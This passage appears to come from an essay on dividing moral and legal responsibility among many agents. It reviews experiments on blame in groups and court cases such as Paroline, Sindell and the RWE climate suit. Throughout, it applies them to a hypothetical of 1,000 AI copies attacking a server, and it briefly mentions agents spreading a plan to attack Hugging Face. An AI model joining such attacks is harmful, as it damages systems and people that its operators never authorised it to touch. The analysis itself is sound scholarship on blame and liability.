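Their explanation is that people also care how critical a player looked in advance. Each player is vital if everybody has to succeed, but if one success is enough, each can reasonably hope that somebody else will provide it. Participants rated how critical the players were before seeing any results, and a simple rule matched their ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.97. The rule gives full criticality to a player the team can't win without, and divides it equally among players when any one of them is enough.

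When the experimenters held criticality fixed, ratings rose with the degree of responsibility. They averaged 48 when two changes were needed to make the player decisive, 58 when one was needed, and 82 or more when the player was already decisive. The degree alone correlated at 0.77 with all the ratings, and adding criticality raised the correlation to 0.90. The but-for test combined with criticality reached 0.89, because the two measures gave very similar predictions for the cases in this experiment. However, the ratings of 48 and 58 count against the but-for test, which would assign those players no responsibility.

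Lagnado and colleagues also found that one decisive player got more blame (95 against 84) when it would have taken three changes, rather than one, to stop that player from being decisive. The degree of responsibility is at its maximum of 1 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

A server that goes down if any copy attacks is like the team in which everybody has to succeed, because the server stays up only if every copy holds back. If the same pattern holds, people would blame each of 1,000 attacking copies more when one request is enough than when all 1,000 are needed. But the degree of responsibility is 1/1,000 in the first case and 1 in the second. People seem to care about whether an act was enough for the harm, which is the side of Sartorio's conflict that the degree leaves out.

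### Do people's numbers add up to one?

When people rate how responsible each of two contributors is for an outcome, the ratings add up to 100%. With more than two contributors, the total is no longer fixed unless the experimenter tells participants to divide a limited number of points. Nordbye and Teigen (2014) report these findings, from experiments by Teigen and Brun (2011), in *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship*.

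Nordbye and Teigen asked Norwegians about the world championship chess match between Magnus Carlsen and Vishy Anand. Before it began, 30 students rated how responsible each player would be for various results, from 0 to 10. Carlsen averaged 5.93 and Anand 4.57. These add up to more than 10, even without the ratings participants gave to support teams, local conditions and chance. Both players got higher ratings for results with large margins. The ratings also shifted when the questions described the same results as Anand's wins and losses instead of Carlsen's, an effect that no measure of responsibility accounts for.

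The instruction to divide points has a strong effect. In *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives*, Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco (2002) put 122 students into groups of two, four, six or eight and gave them what they said was an intelligence test. They told each group, at random, that it had done well or badly, and asked the members to divide 100 points of responsibility among themselves.

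| Group size | Points each member took | Equal share | Rating of own contribution (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.8 | 50.0 | 4.42 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 25.0 | 4.03 |
| 6 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 4.23 |
| 8 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 3.56 |

The points follow 1/n closely. But the same people also rated their own contribution on a scale with no fixed total, and that rating fell by only about a fifth between the smallest and largest groups, while the points fell by three-quarters. Although contribution isn't quite the same as responsibility, much of the fall in points seems to have come from having only 100 to give out.

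Members also divided the points unevenly among the others. In groups of eight, the other member rated most responsible received an average of 12.4 points more than the one rated least responsible. Students who thought somebody else had led the group gave themselves an average of 19.6 points, compared with 31.8 for those who named no other leader. Part of that gap reflects group size, since hardly anyone in a pair named the other as leader.

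People tend to overestimate their own share of a group's work. According to Cosmos' *Work in a big team?*, Juliana Schroeder and her colleagues asked 699 business students what proportion of their group's work they had done. Each group's claims usually added up to more than 100%, and to more than 140% in the largest groups.

### What a middling rating means

All these experiments treat a rating of 5 out of 10 as a moderate amount of responsibility, but it could instead mean that the participant isn't sure. Baron and colleagues, who deny that causation comes in degrees, use this second interpretation to dismiss the rating data.

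*Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022) only partly supports the reading that Baron and colleagues prefer. It reanalysed four earlier studies and found that most ratings sat at particular points on the scale, as if people were answering yes or no, though some fell in between. In a new experiment, confident people gave more categorical answers and unsure people gave more graded ones, which fits that reading. But in a further experiment, confidence did not explain away the effects of the causal structure, of how normal an event was, or of the number of candidate causes. People apparently give middling ratings both because they are unsure and because they see causation as a matter of degree.

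In a sample of 3,020 people, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues found that how normal an event is affects how sure people are about whether it was a cause (*Measuring and Modeling Confidence in Human Causal Judgment*, 2021). An attack by 1,000 copies of a machine is not a normal event, so ratings of it might reflect uncertainty more than ratings of a lost game do.

### Punishing and choosing

People may assign blame differently when something is at stake than when they only give ratings. In *Pivotality and responsibility attribution in sequential voting* (2015), by the economists Björn Bartling, Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy, participants voted one after another on how to split money between themselves and people who had no vote. The people without a vote could then pay to punish individual voters, and they punished the voter who cast the deciding vote for an unfair split more than others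 who had voted for it. Some voters also seemed to vote so that someone else would have to cast the deciding vote.

No measure in the earlier sections predicts this if we apply it to the final tally. Suppose three people vote in turn and a proposal needs two votes to pass. If the first two vote yes and the third votes no, both yes votes were necessary, so each has a degree of 1 and a share of 1/2. The Shapley value averages over all the orders in which people could join, so it can't reflect the actual order of the votes, which the people who did the punishing evidently thought mattered.

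People's judgments also depend on whether harm results. LMU Munich's *Perceptions of blame and due punishment in group transgressions* describes experiments in which people chose punishments for offenders who had acted alone or in groups. Participants punished members of a group less than a lone offender when someone had died, but equally when a murder attempt had failed. The researchers think that people divide a concrete harm among those who caused it and, without a harm, have nothing to divide. Zimmerman objects to this kind of division, so his view is at odds with how these participants punished, whatever its merits as a theory of guilt.

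People also distinguish those who make a decision from those who carry it out. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), one company made the decisions about a faulty oil rig and another installed it. Participants held the first company more responsible. If people saw AI copies as installers, they would presumably put most of the blame on whoever gave the instructions.

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech had some participants decide alone whether to accept money in return for the killing of one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and eight mice died if at least one member accepted. People in groups were more likely to accept. The effect also appeared when the experiment used charity donations instead of mice, and it depended mainly on how likely people thought their own choice was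 to decide the result.

Suppose a member of a group thinks that each of the other seven has a 50% chance of accepting. All seven will refuse with probability 1/128, so accepting adds only 8/128, or about 0.06, to the expected number of dead mice. Someone who decides alone and accepts adds one. By the but-for test, accepting is far less serious in the group.

Dividing responsibility into equal shares gives the opposite result. If m others also accept, the member's share of the eight mice is 8/(m + 1). The expected share is about two mice, twice what a person deciding alone is responsible for, and it can't fall below one whatever the member believes about the others. Participants who went by shares would therefore have accepted less often in groups. The actual participants accepted more often, which suggests that they went by the difference their own act would make, although participants in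 the rating experiments did not excuse others on that ground.

### From four players to a thousand copies

Most teams in the rating experiments had four members, Forsyth and colleagues' largest groups had eight, and no team had close to a thousand. Formulas that give similar results for four players can give very different results for a thousand, as the route-counting measure of Zultan and colleagues shows.

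If n agents act and q acts are enough to produce the outcome, an agent becomes decisive when any n − q of the others hold back. Each choice of those n − q agents is a different way for the agent to become decisive, and the number of choices can grow very quickly with n.

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Counting routes |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 election | 1 | 1 |
| 11–0 election | 1/6 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 copies, 1 needed | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
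| 1,000 copies, 2 needed | 1/999 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 copies, 600 needed | 1/401 | almost 1 |

The measure fits ratings better for small teams, but it removes the contrast between the 11–0 and 6–5 elections that Chockler and Halpern wanted to capture. With a thousand copies, it also makes each copy about 500 times as responsible if the harm takes two requests instead of one, so a measure that predicts ratings in a four-player game can be useless for a group that large.

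Rating scales are also too coarse to measure very small degrees of responsibility. A degree of 1/1,000 would be 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 10, and nobody could place a slider that precisely. Experiments with such scales can't show whether people think a thousandth of the responsibility is a small amount or nothing. They could show whether ratings level off above zero as the group grows, but only if researchers tested much larger groups.

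The players also differ from copies in ways that might matter. Each player succeeds or fails independently, and a participant can imagine one doing better while the rest stay the same. That is harder to imagine with copies that share a policy. People may blame the model as a whole, much as they would blame the manufacturer, not each item, for a faulty batch.

The results about roles probably transfer better because they don't depend on the number of agents. People gave more blame to the player the team couldn't do without and to the company that decided, so they would probably give more to a coordinator than to its 1,000 workers. Blame in chains is less certain. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how people assign blame when an action spreads from person to person, as the plan to attack Hugging Face spread among agents.

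### Thousands of offenders and one victim

When nobody has to pay compensation, officials can often avoid dividing responsibility into numerical shares. Lagnado and colleagues describe a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them. The post-mortem found three wounds, each of which could have killed him, and therefore treated all three shots as causes, as the NESS test does. The inquest ruled each shot lawful without having to decide whether a marksman had caused a third of the death.

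In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court had to decide how much compensation one of many offenders owed a young woman whose uncle had abused her as a child. Images of the abuse had circulated among thousands of people, and Doyle Paroline had possessed two of them. She put her losses at nearly $3.4 million, mostly for lost income and treatment. A federal statute required offenders like Paroline to pay the full amount of the victim's losses, but nobody could show that those losses would have been any smaller without him.

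The justices divided along lines that match the measures:

- Chief Justice Roberts and two others would have awarded nothing. They thought the statute required proof of the losses that Paroline himself had caused, and that Congress should change it if it wanted another result.
- Justice Sotomayor would have held Paroline liable for the whole amount, along with every other offender, although the victim could collect it only once.
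- The majority of five ordered an amount in keeping with Paroline's "relative role in the causal process". It should not be severe, but it should not be "token or nominal" either.

The majority gave judges no formula but suggested factors to consider, including how many offenders courts had convicted or were likely to convict, how many there were altogether, how many images the defendant had, and whether he had passed them on. The choice between the first two numbers can greatly change the award. If 5,000 people had possessed the images, an equal share of $3.4 million would be $680. If courts ever convicted only 500 of them, dividing by that number would give $6,800, and those convicted would also be covering the shares of everyone else.

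In this case, a small contribution to the harm counted mainly because each offender had knowingly joined in the wrong. The majority thought it would be anomalous to turn away a victim harmed by many people just because none of them had caused the harm alone. This is a good reason to reject the but-for test, but it doesn't settle whether a judge should order $680 or $6,800.

In 2018 Congress set a minimum of $3,000 for each offender convicted of trafficking in such images, which includes possessing them. Above that minimum, the amount still depends on the offender's relative role. Congress also capped the victim's total recovery at her losses, so the limit worked out earlier for copies applies. If her losses are $3.4 million, payments of $3,000 reach the cap after about 1,133 offenders. Once she has recovered everything, the remaining defendants are no longer liable. Offenders are therefore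 treated unequally, since one convicted late may owe nothing for the same act.

### Paying by market share

The problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) was an unidentified manufacturer rather than redundant causes. Judith Sindell developed tumours that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and many years later nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken.

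The California Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that a woman whose mother had taken DES could sue without identifying the maker, provided that the companies she sued had together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would then pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

The surplus was probably zero in Sindell's case. One company, or a few, had supplied the pills and passed the but-for test or something close to it, while the others had done nothing to her. The firing squad with one live gun has the same structure. Like each marksman's degree of blame, a company's market share is an expected value. It estimates the probability that the company did all the harm, rather than the portion of the harm it did.

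Market-share liability is easier to justify than the award in *Paroline*. If many women sue, a company with a tenth of the market pays about a tenth of all the damages, which is roughly the harm its own pills did, even though the amount is wrong in nearly every individual case. The same method would suit an attack in which a single copy deleted a database and the logs didn't show which operator had launched it. Operators could pay in proportion to how many copies they were running. The method wouldn't help with a server that 1,000 requests brought down together, because there is no unidentified culprit.

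### Half a percent of the world's emissions

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in Huaraz, Peru, lives below a lake that melting glaciers have swollen. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, asking it to pay 0.47% of the cost of protecting his property against a flood. That percentage was the share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions he attributed to the company.

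RWE's emissions would have failed the but-for test, because the glaciers would have melted without them. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm nevertheless accepted in May 2025 that a large emitter can in principle be liable for the cost of protection against the resulting danger, in proportion to its share of emissions. Lliuya lost because the danger to his house was too small. The court's experts put the chance that a flood would reach it in the next 30 years at about 1%, and they expected little damage if one did.

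RWE's tiny share could count because emissions mix and add up. A tonne from a power station in Germany has the same effect as a tonne from anywhere else, so the tonne is an obvious unit to count. Braham and van Hees's method of counting each unit of waste as a separate act gives the same answer. The claim also relied on a German rule about interference with property that doesn't require fault. Lliuya therefore didn't have to show that RWE had done anything wrong by running its power stations, whereas Paroline was a criminal and the makers of DES were accused of negligence.

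This leaves the court with a problem the others avoided, because everybody who drives a car or heats a house also emits carbon dioxide. If fault is unnecessary and any contribution is enough, Lliuya could sue them too. It would be sensible to limit liability to emitters large enough to be worth suing, but that is a practical limit, and a court would have to choose where to set it.

An operator of a thousand copies is more like RWE than Paroline. RWE's 0.47% share covered an enormous number of tonnes of emissions, and nobody had to put a value on a single tonne. If two operators' copies brought down a server, a court could likewise divide the damages in proportion to the number of requests each operator's copies had sent, without valuing each request. It would need a figure for each copy only if every copy had a different owner. Each owner would then be in a position close to Paroline's, arguing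 that a thousandth of the damage is too little to matter.
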